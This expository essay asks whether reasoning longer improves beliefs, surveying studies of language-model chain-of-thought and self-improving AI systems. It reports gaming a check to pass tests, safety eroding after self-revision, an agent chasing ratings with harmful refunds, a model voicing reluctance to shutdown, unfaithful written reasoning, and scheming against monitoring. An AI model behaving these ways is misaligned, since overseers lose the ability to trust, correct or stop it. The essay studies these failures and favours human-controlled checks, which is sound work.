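A small average error does not guarantee that the robot will eventually stop making large errors. Suppose it misjudges its evening choice by $4 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without end. After a million days it has made seven such errors, and its average error is far below a cent. On each of those days it may prefer to install the wire, and in a real greenhouse the wire would still be there the next morning. The note also has no named author and appears in no journal, so its proofs should be treated as provisional.

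### Early judgements and later ones

Updateless agents have another problem, which arises from thinking rather than acting. They evaluate every choice by their initial credences, whereas the woman would rather be guided by her views at the end of the year. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that kept the commitments its earliest self would have wanted might be bound by ones that make no sense.

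They illustrate what they want instead with a variation on Omega's coin. The coin now has an unknown bias, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. Suppose that after tails, Omega asks only what the agent would have done after the same practice tosses and then heads. The agent should then use the practice tosses to estimate the chance of heads, and pay the $10 if that chance is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent does best by ignoring the ones it saw and always paying, as if the coin were fair.

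In both cases the agent judges by its initial credences, but in the first it behaves as though it had learned from the tosses. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to learn from its own thinking in the same way, unless it has a special reason not to. They don't yet know how to do this. A toss is a definite observation, but it is unclear what an agent observes when it just thinks for longer.

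Sam Eisenstat has suggested treating the agent's whole list of later credences as the observation. He defines the agent's present credence in a claim, given that its later credences will be a certain list, as the credence in that claim on the list. This is strong self-trust applied to the complete list instead of a single number. He also requires a form of the martingale condition. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent could meet these requirements by being certain that its credences will never change, and then be surprised every day when they did. They regard this as a sign that the construction still lacks some rule of good reasoning.

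More recently, Demski has set these problems aside to work on agents that do update on what they learn. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the AI safety research programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, one for human progress in science and philosophy and the other for progress in AI. He wants to know when one should trust the other, a question the published theorems about logical inductors don't answer.

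## Whether language models improve their beliefs by thinking longer

The greenhouse robot is hypothetical, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already think longer in a fairly literal sense. Before answering a question, a model can write pages of reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Developers hope this will improve the answer, and on mathematics and programming problems it usually does.

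Researchers can also ask a model hundreds of questions, compare its opinions before and after reasoning, and look for a pattern in the changes. Nobody can test the woman with the population question this way.

### Predicting the change from the first opinion

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from the martingale condition, which requires one's present credence to equal the expected value of one's future credence. The paper tests six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The first is about future events and comes from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite counterarguments. The third is whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

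Each model wrote its reasoning in separate steps. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the steps in order and recorded a probability for the answer "yes" before the first step and after each later one. He and colleagues used a second model because models' own confidence ratings are often unreliable.

They then fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 \cdot b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

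Here b_prior is the earlier credence, Δb is the change that follows, and ε is the residual. The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. If it is positive, credences that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than those that start low, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Suppose the slope is 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 stays the same on average. A credence of 0.8 will rise to 0.83 on average, and a credence of 0.2 will fall to 0.17. A reasoner who knew this about herself would be at 0.8 while expecting to end up at 0.83, so the bookie from the earlier examples could take a guaranteed three cents from her. To avoid this loss, her credence can rise more often than it falls only if the falls are large enough to cancel out the rises.

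When models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, and statistically significant in 48 of those 51. The average score for a single step of reasoning was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. If the drift continued at the same rate for five steps, again assuming no drift at a credence of one half, a credence of 0.6 would reach about 0.62 on a forecasting question and 0.66 on a ChangeMyView question.

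Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 without it. Telling them to argue only for their existing view raised the average to 0.082. It is puzzling that the three negative scores also came from models given this second instruction, all in paper reviews.

He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each other from opposite sides, and concluded that debate reduces entrenchment. This seems right for forecasting, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. But in paper reviews, the score was higher with debate than without it in 13 of 18 cases. DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, was less prone to entrenchment than the other models.

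### What the score can reveal

A positive Martingale Score shows that either the earlier credences or the later ones are flawed, but not which. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.7 or 0.3, and the answer it favors is right nine times out of ten. Reasoning then moves it from 0.7 to 0.9, or from 0.3 to 0.1. Its score is 1, far above any in the experiment, but its expected squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.09 because reasoning corrects initial credences that were too close to one half.

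Judging whether the drift was harmful requires comparing it with the truth. On forecasting questions, He and colleagues found that setups with scores further from zero also had larger squared errors. A model that always answered "50 percent" would have an error of 0.25. A score of zero corresponded to an error slightly below that, and a score of 0.04 to an error slightly above it. This suggests that the entrenchment was mostly not a correction of excessive caution. However, a correlation between setups doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors, since a model that knows little about the news might be both entrenched and wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the relationship holds for paper reviews, and ChangeMyView has no correct answers to compare against.

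Even so, the models' credences moved slightly closer to the truth on average as they reasoned. A person with this record would have some reason to prefer her later credences to her first ones, though she would do better if she also corrected them for the drift.

A score of zero proves even less, because a model would get one if it never changed its credences, or if its reasoning worked like the coin-toss pill and moved them at random, up as much as down. A model that added five percentage points to every credence would plainly violate the martingale condition, but it would also score zero because the slope doesn't detect a uniform drift.

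The judge, GPT-4o, is another weak point. He et al. instructed it to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so strictly speaking they measured how the reasoning changed GPT-4o's opinion. If GPT-4o tends to become more confident as it reads a one-sided argument, some of the measured entrenchment may come from GPT-4o rather than the model being tested. Its ratings correlated well with those of two human evaluators, at 0.88 and 0.72, but each evaluator rated only about twenty problems.

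### Reacting to new evidence

A later experiment with newer models found the opposite fault. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models to plan laboratory experiments. One task was to find the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a few combinations to test and then saw the results, which the researchers looked up in existing data. A judge model read the planning model's reasoning and estimated how likely that model thought it was that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination.

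Every model's score was negative. After seeing the next results, a model tended to lower its ratings of options it had rated highly and raise its ratings of options it had rated poorly. The models drew stronger conclusions from a few noisy measurements than the data justified, so their beliefs changed too much. The largest change came after the first results, when beliefs moved about three times as far as they did in later rounds.

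An unreliable judge could produce this pattern by itself. If a model's real credence stays at 0.5 but the judge reads it as 0.6, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model's credence will seem to have fallen. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational reasoner with a noisy judge and got a score of −0.035. They removed this bias by predicting each change from the reading one round before the two being compared, since its error is unrelated to theirs. The simulated reasoner's score was then indistinguishable from zero, but the language models still over-reacted.

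He and colleagues made no such correction. If their judge's errors were also random, the correction would have made their positive scores larger.

The two results are compatible, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning about information they already had, while Akke and colleagues gave models new measurements in every round. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also found over-reaction to new data. Qwen3-32B predicted the next number in a series for 40 rounds. When successive numbers were unrelated, for each point it raised its forecast, the forecast was too high by an average of 0.46 points.

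Whether a model changes its beliefs too much or too little may also depend on how long an exchange has lasted. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), when Llama 3.1 70B played the same game repeatedly, it changed its beliefs by about the right amount at first, but too little later. So someone who knows only that a model will keep reasoning can't tell which error to expect.

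### Answers that survive reasoning

Reasoning that often left wrong answers in place would be a more direct sign of trouble. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers a question directly, then again with a full chain of thought. When the first answer was wrong, the reasoning often led to the same wrong answer. The first answer may have influenced the second, or the model may have misunderstood the question in the same way both times. Either way, agreement between the two answers is weak evidence that they are right.

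Reasoning can also reduce bias towards existing beliefs. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their conclusions when given conflicting evidence. It found a significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. But when Qwen3-32B used its extended thinking mode, the bias nearly disappeared on one of the two problem types, which involved rules with exceptions.

A model can also become more coherent by answering the same question repeatedly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and calculated the exact probability it gave to each option. These probabilities drifted for about five answers, violating the martingale condition, and then settled. Starting the model off with a few answers it had given independently shortened the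 drift, as did training it to be consistent.

This makes the model's probabilities more useful as a summary of its uncertainty, and the training didn't reduce its accuracy. But the model learned nothing about the question between one answer and the next. A model that was certain of a wrong option from the start would satisfy the condition perfectly by repeating that option indefinitely.

### Correcting its own work

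Researchers can also ask a model to review its answer without telling it whether the answer was right. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models frequently failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and got better results, but these depended heavily on the task.

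The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, in which the model must label statements true or false so that a long logical formula comes out true. Finding the right labels can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by going through the formula. A second attempt removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35 percent to 65 percent. No model changed more than about 2 percent of its answers from right to wrong.

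Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on multiple-choice questions from a collection of difficult reasoning problems, where it revised many answers but couldn't identify which ones needed revision. It changed 12.75 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35 to 34.5 percent.

Several models improved on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but this is harder to interpret because four of the five began with less than 17 percent correct on its multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among five options would get 20 percent, so a model that discarded its first answers and guessed might also have improved.

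Stav and colleagues also asked two language models to rate how easily the answers to each type of reasoning problem could be checked. Self-correction tended to help more when answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. On types that needed little reasoning and had little to check, such as recommending films, self-correction made almost no difference or lowered accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played *Codenames*, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another guess certain words. It replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower as a result.

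Language models seem to correct themselves more dependably when they have outside information. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that models improved both with and without it, but more consistently when they could consult authoritative sources.

These averages are a good reason to let a model check its answers to logic puzzles, but they are little evidence about population ethics, which has no formula to check an answer against. The trend in the ratings even suggests that self-correction will help least with questions like this. Researchers could still observe whether a model settles on an answer. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated self-correction converges, and attributes this to the model becoming less uncertain. But a model would converge whether it had found the right answer or merely stopped looking for objections.

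### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt states that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right without extended reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent right when told to reason for longer. In its written reasoning, the model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

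Another version imitated famous puzzles. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models matched the question to the birthday paradox and tried to solve that. OpenAI's o3 did better when the questions contained more irrelevant material, apparently because it disguised the familiar puzzle.

They also asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours spent studying were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sounded relevant but predicted the grades poorly. This shift largely disappeared when the prompt included a few other students with their actual grades.

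So the extra reasoning did harm when the model had only plausible stories, but very little harm when it had some results to compare them with. This should worry the woman with the population question, since she will spend her year on plausible considerations and has no results to compare them with.

However, Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to cause problems for models, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. In a version of the task with distracting computer code in place of the probabilities, o3's accuracy rose when it had to reason for longer.

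Some of their other comparisons are less reliable. In these, they let the models decide how long to reason, took five answers to each question, and ranked the answers by length. When the prompt contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from 70 percent for the shortest answers to 30 percent for the longest. But a model may write more because it has become confused, in which case stopping it early wouldn't help. When the researchers told R1 how long to reason, its accuracy did not fall in this way. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that when small models tried to correct themselves, their accuracy also declined with the length of their reasoning, but the same doubt applies.

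*Value Leakage* (2026) examined estimation questions on which a model's values favoured answers on one side of a threshold, the "good" side. In most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But the first estimate in the reasoning also mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the good side 92 percent of the time when its first estimate was there, and 48 percent of the time when its first estimate was on the bad side. First estimates on the bad side were also followed by longer reasoning. The longer chains of thought may therefore have been less biased because more of them started with an estimate on the bad side, rather than because thinking longer reduced the bias.

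The figures also suggest that estimates drift predictably toward the good side. Roughly half of the estimates that began on the bad side moved to the good side, but only 8 percent of those that began on the good side moved to the bad side. If half had started on each side, 70 percent would have finished on the good side.

Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they minded being turned off, a question with no correct answer to compare with. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed no objection in 60 percent of its answers after little reasoning and 47 percent after a lot. With no reasoning it tended to deny having any preference, whereas after long reasoning it often described a reluctance to stop and wondered whether that reluctance was real. For o3, the share of answers expressing no objection rose slightly with more reasoning, from 72 to 76 percent. These percentages don't show whether longer reasoning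 made either model's answers more accurate.

### Written reasoning and the process behind it

The woman with the population question lacks a written account of how her thinking goes. A chain of thought might seem to provide one for a language model, and if it were accurate, people could read it and judge the model's thinking.

A model's written reasoning is often an inaccurate account of how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. In other cases, a model made a mistake in its written steps and still gave the right answer, without mentioning a correction. Following those steps would have given a different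 result, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

How often models give inaccurate accounts of their reasoning depends on what counts as accurate. In a typical test, researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" and look at cases where the model switches to C. If its reasoning never mentions the professor, they may call it unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to look for points in favour of C, which then convince it. That would be a fair defence of the written steps, but a reader deciding whether to believe the answer would still want to know that the hint had influenced it.

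In other tests, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or rephrase it, and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One earlier experiment found that models trained to reason at length were considerably more faithful than others, but it used only one kind of hint.

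A model's account of its plans can be unreliable too. In Akke and colleagues' experiments, models mentioned exploring new possibilities in 92 percent of their reasoning texts. But how strongly they expressed this intention did not correlate with how unusual their choices were, or with how much those choices differed from what they had already tried. The researchers think the models tried to explore but did it badly because they stayed close to the results they had already seen. Telling them to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed the list of past results and let the models consult a statistical program instead, the models' choices matched their stated intentions more closely.

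Even a perfectly accurate chain of thought would describe only how a model handled one question. Readers would still have to judge whether that was a good way to think, as they would with the neuroscientist's forecast of the woman's year.

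## Accepting changes that an AI system makes to itself

An AI system revises itself when it uses its reasoning to change its own instructions, code, stored beliefs or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A chain of thought usually affects one answer, but a self-revision can affect every answer the system gives from then on, including its decisions about what to revise next.

When an AI system revises itself, it proposes a change, someone or something tests the change, and a rule accepts or rejects it. An accepted change produces a successor, which proposes the next change. Each stage applies some standard of good reasoning, and these standards may differ. For example, a company's engineers might write the tests and let the system choose which changes to try. After twenty rounds the tests may still be the same, but the proposals will come from a system that none of the engineers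 wrote.

The woman with the population question also revises herself, since each book she reads may change how she judges the next one, but she has no test to run between books. AI systems can often run a test between changes to themselves, and their record gives some idea of how much testing can help.

### Waiting for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. One part of the program interacts with the world, for instance by controlling a robot, while another searches for proofs. The program's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that gives the value of each outcome. They can include the laws of probability, so the program can prove claims about what to expect when outcomes are uncertain.

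The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a new program and a proof. The machine switches to the new program as soon as it has proved

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the present program})$$

where u is expected utility. The right-hand side includes the value of any better program that the present one might find by searching for longer. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine never grabs a small improvement when it would do better to wait.

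The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. In Schmidhuber's example, it is eight in the evening, the fridge is empty, and the shops close at half past eight. A robot has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying to plan.

The original program's standard governs every change. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. When people asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later change from being destructive, he answered that the proof justifying the first change must already cover all the later changes that follow from it. The machine must therefore prove a lot about a successor that will rely on proofs nobody has found yet, and Löb's theorem limits what the machine can establish about such proofs in advance.

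A proof of benefit is also only as good as the utility function. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, because its utility function counts this as an improvement. To have such a machine think well about population ethics, the woman would first have to express "thinking well" as a utility function, which she can't do. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that proving an improvement in utility is different from proving that an agent can now solve problems that were beyond its resources.

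Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. He thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because humans couldn't do much without a proof either. But engineers adopt unproven changes all the time after trying them out. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that lets an AI programmer run tests. The tool sounds certain to help, but it may confuse the system, depending on how developers trained the underlying model. It would be very hard to prove in advance whether the tool will help, but fairly easy to find out by trying it.

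### Trying changes out

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system revises a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. The model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the program around it.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system tests the copy on ten programming tasks, on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on 200 in total if it ranks among the best. Any copy that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

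After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from existing software projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt.

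The gains carried over to another benchmark and another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench experiment scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues gave both agents a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the first solved 19 percent. In another version of the experiment, the first agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the agents in the main experiment did get better at revising agents.

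Choosing the highest scorer from many variants exaggerates progress. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 40 percent of tasks, and each is tested on 50 tasks. The luckiest will typically score about 56 percent, although it is no better than the rest. This may have happened on the Polyglot benchmark, where the best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The first agent, which was not selected for its score, got 14 percent on those 50 tasks and 14.2 percent on the full benchmark. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks corrects for this luck.

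A higher score doesn't help if the agent got it without doing what the test was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a separate experiment on a different fault, one agent got a perfect score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault.

People chose the tests in these experiments and wrote the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. The agents could choose what to change, but they couldn't edit those rules. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher coding score would also be better at improving itself, since revising its own code is a programming task.

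### Good programmers with disappointing descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. It measured how well the scores that guide a search predict an agent's long-term value, meaning roughly how good its descendants eventually become. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and the similar Self-Improving Coding Agent, the correlations on two benchmarks ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. Even at the highest correlation, the scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in long-term value.

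Wang and colleagues proposed judging an agent by its whole family. Let S be the number of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants together, and F the number they failed. The estimate of the agent's promise is

$$\frac{S}{S+F}$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests, but its two children pass only 20 and 10. Agent B passes 20, and its children pass 30 and 40. A is the better programmer, but its family's pass rate is 40 percent and B's is 60, so the search should usually continue from B.

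This estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-term value. It has an advantage because it uses results from some of the descendants whose success it is meant to predict. Still, it made the search more efficient. The best agent it found solved 56.67 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 53.33 and 50 percent for the other two methods, and the search took less than half the computing time.

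Wang and colleagues also prove that someone who knew the true long-term value of every family could do whatever a Gödel machine would do. The proof assumes that people can repeat every test under the same conditions, that searching for proofs uses no resources, and that only the final agent matters. Those assumptions suit a laboratory better than a robot that has to finish an errand by a deadline.

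A person could judge her own thinking in this way. If the woman spent a month studying logic, her views on population ethics might be no better at the end of the month but much better eleven months later. But a family record takes time to accumulate. When an agent has just proposed a change, the new version has no descendants, so the estimate is just that version's own score. The low correlations show that this score is a poor guide to where the change will lead.

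Some newer designs let systems change more of the process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that generates instructions for the next revision. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can edit this procedure too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions an agent that rewrites its own tools while working on a job, which leaves less opportunity to test the new tools first. As systems take over more of these stages, people have more reason to keep control of the tests.

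### Improvements that damage something else

An accurate test of one quality can miss the damage a change does to another. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) warns that benchmark gains alone don't establish that a system is safe, or that it has improved outside the range of the tests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such damage by testing the safety of AI systems before and after the systems revised themselves.

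In one experiment, a coding agent based on a large version of the model Qwen3-Coder practised on ordinary software problems for three rounds. It summarised what it had learned and kept the summaries as a memory, while the model's weights stayed the same. With these summaries available, the agent refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent before the practice. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

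Shao and colleagues also studied models that train on tasks they invent for themselves. All of the models they tested became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They measured two of the models every ten steps during training and found that safety declined gradually.

In another experiment, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds of simulated conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its behaviour had become much worse.

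The agent read the evidence correctly, since the customer really was pleased. If its aim was to get high ratings, its new policy may have been sensible. But the company wanted its money as well as satisfied customers. So a successor can reason well from what it has learned, and its developers still might not trust it, just as the woman didn't trust a switch to her brother's credences.

A revision can also be harmful even if it looks harmless to anyone who reads it. An automatic search for a better way to organise a coding agent's work led to a design in which the agent makes three attempts and combines them into one answer. This improved its programming, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

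These results have limits. In the main test of how agents learn bad habits from past successes, the researchers wrote the agents' histories themselves. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, harming the customer or the company, and never did so without the histories. The test shows the effect of such a history, but not how often an agent would acquire one. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, nobody was attacking these systems or trying to make them unsafe, and the tests used to improve them did not detect the damage.

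Once researchers had measured the damage, they could reduce it, but their remedies did not repair it completely. Telling the coding agent that its memories were for reference, and that it must decide independently, raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Additional safety training for a model that had trained itself raised its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below its original level.

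### Models that help to build their successors

Leading models already contribute to the development of their successors, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A whole company then proposes, tests and accepts the changes. A model may write much of the code and suggest some of the experiments, while employees decide what to keep.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude a larger role. They asked it to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Claude proposed training methods and data, saw how they affected scores on several safety benchmarks, and tried again. It also had to preserve the models' general abilities, so it could not correct the behaviour by making a model useless.

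Claude found a fix for all ten problems. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had experimented on. This matters for self-revision because a developer may want to test a change on a small model before risking it on a large one.

Researchers ran two checks that were independent of Claude's search. They withheld some benchmarks until the end, and they used a separate program to simulate long conversations with a hostile user. The withheld tests are much better evidence than the ones Claude could see, because it could not tailor its methods to them. However, people chose all the tests, so the tests would miss any kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to include. Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures partly because public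 benchmarks already measured them.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem closer to the one an earlier system faces with its successor. The agents had to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they did better than human researchers. If such methods prove reliable, a system could help supervise a successor whose reasoning it can't fully follow, though people would still have to decide whether the supervisor's standards were good enough to pass on.

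*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating automated research by its output and evaluating it by the process that produced it. Researchers can use benchmarks to evaluate the output. For a question like the woman's, they would have to rely more on evaluating the process, and a model's written reasoning is not a dependable guide to that process. Both kinds of evaluation become harder if the system is scheming, meaning that it deliberately deceives its overseers to pursue its own aims.

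Checking also takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half reviewing it. If a model writes all the code instantly, they can at most double their output unless they review faster. The easiest way to review faster is to review less carefully.

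### Arguments that a change is safe

A developer can also require a written argument, which other industries call a safety case, before accepting a change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing systems as well as deploying them, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. Under this approach, a company would have to explain why a round of self-revision was safe enough before starting it.

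Such an argument has an advantage over a list of test results because it must include the reasons the tests are relevant. For example, a safety case for the coding agent with three attempts would need the claim that better programming doesn't make it more willing to write harmful code. A reader might ask for evidence of this, and the refusal tests would then have revealed the problem. But she can ask only about gaps she recognises, and if the system writes its own safety case, she also has to decide how much to trust its arguments.

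The rules also have to apply to systems that stay inside the company, because a model that revises its successor can do lasting damage without being released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the risk is that they get around its oversight.

### Conclusions that count as warnings

The woman can't say in advance which arguments ought to persuade her, but she may be able to name some conclusions that would make her suspect her year had gone wrong. If she came to believe she should poison the town's water supply to prevent overpopulation, she would do better to see a doctor than to act on the belief, even if she couldn't find the mistake in her reasoning.

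Developers can give an AI system similar instructions. In its 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, Anthropic tells the model to treat some conclusions as signs of faulty reasoning. This can be ordinary reasoning about evidence, though it may sound like a refusal to follow an argument.

Suppose a system's moral reasoning is faulty one time in 20. Faulty reasoning leads it to conclude "I should switch off my monitoring" one time in 100, while sound reasoning does so one time in 10,000. Out of 200,000 cases, 10,000 will involve faulty reasoning, and 100 of those will end in this conclusion. Of the 190,000 sound cases, only 19 will. So if the system reaches this conclusion, the chance that its reasoning is faulty rises from 5 percent to about 84 percent.

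The rule doesn't require anyone to define good reasoning or find the error. It works much like Briggs's correction for expected error, with a large correction for certain conclusions and a small one for others. But somebody has to estimate the rates, and in this example the system will also reject 19 sound arguments. The list of suspect conclusions can also include correct ones. In 1700, some people would probably have listed the claim that women should vote as proof that a person had lost her mind.

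A further problem is that a self-revising system might revise the rule itself. It might have what look like good reasons, since the rule will sometimes have blocked a sound argument. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that can't be modified and that can evaluate and halt the rest. In Schmidhuber's design, by contrast, no part of the software is fixed, and he argues that this is why the machine can make the best possible changes. This is an advantage if the original utility function and axioms are right. If they may be mistaken, a fixed part that can stop the machine seems worth some loss of efficiency, although that part may be mistaken too.

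### Small steps that somebody can undo

A system's approval of its own revision is very weak evidence that the revision is good, because the system is unlikely to propose a change it disapproves of. A system with poor judgement may also approve just as firmly as one with good judgement. Suppose half of the proposed changes are good, and the system approves 99 percent of the good ones and 95 percent of the bad ones. Its approval then raises the chance that a change is good from 50 to 51 percent.

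An independent test that passes 90 percent of the good changes and 20 percent of the bad ones would raise the chance that a passing change is good from 50 to 82 percent. But if the bad changes make the system less honest, and the test measures only programming, it might pass 90 percent of both. The chance would then stay at 50 percent, and passing more tests of programming wouldn't raise it.

Small changes are easier to check than large ones, because a reviewer can see what each one does and trace any damage to its source. However, small losses can accumulate. Suppose a system refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, and each revision lowers that rate by half a percentage point. A test with 200 requests has a typical random error of about one and a half points, which would hide the effect of a single revision. After 40 revisions, the rate would fall to 75 percent. Engineers who compared each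 version only with the one before might approve all 40, whereas a comparison with the first version would reveal the decline.

Being able to reverse a change also helps. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on a method that periodically reviews a system's changes to itself and undoes those that haven't been observed to increase the rate of reward. It may therefore later undo a change that looked good at first, once the longer-term effects are clear. The method still uses reward as the standard, so it would probably have kept the customer service agent's generous refunds if reward meant high ratings.

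To see when checking is worth its cost, suppose a change has a 90 percent chance of earning a company $10 and a 10 percent chance of costing it $200. If engineers can undo the change after noticing the harm, the loss falls to $20. They can also pay $3 for a check that catches nine out of ten harmful changes but wrongly rejects two out of ten good ones. The expected value of each policy is as follows.

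| | Accept without a check | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can undo the change | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| Engineers can't undo the change | −$11.00 | $2.20 |

A company that rejected every change an AI system made to itself would gain nothing and miss some real improvements. Checking a change before accepting it isn't worth the effort if engineers can undo it, but if they can't, the check makes an otherwise bad risk reasonable. A company with limited time for review should therefore spend most of it on changes that would be hard to reverse.

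These figures hold only if the engineers notice the harm in time. They can restore the customer service agent's old memory, but they can't easily recover the refunds. If an agent has leaked private data, restoring its code won't make the data private again. The successor also shouldn't decide whether to undo the change, because it will judge by the standards the change gave it.

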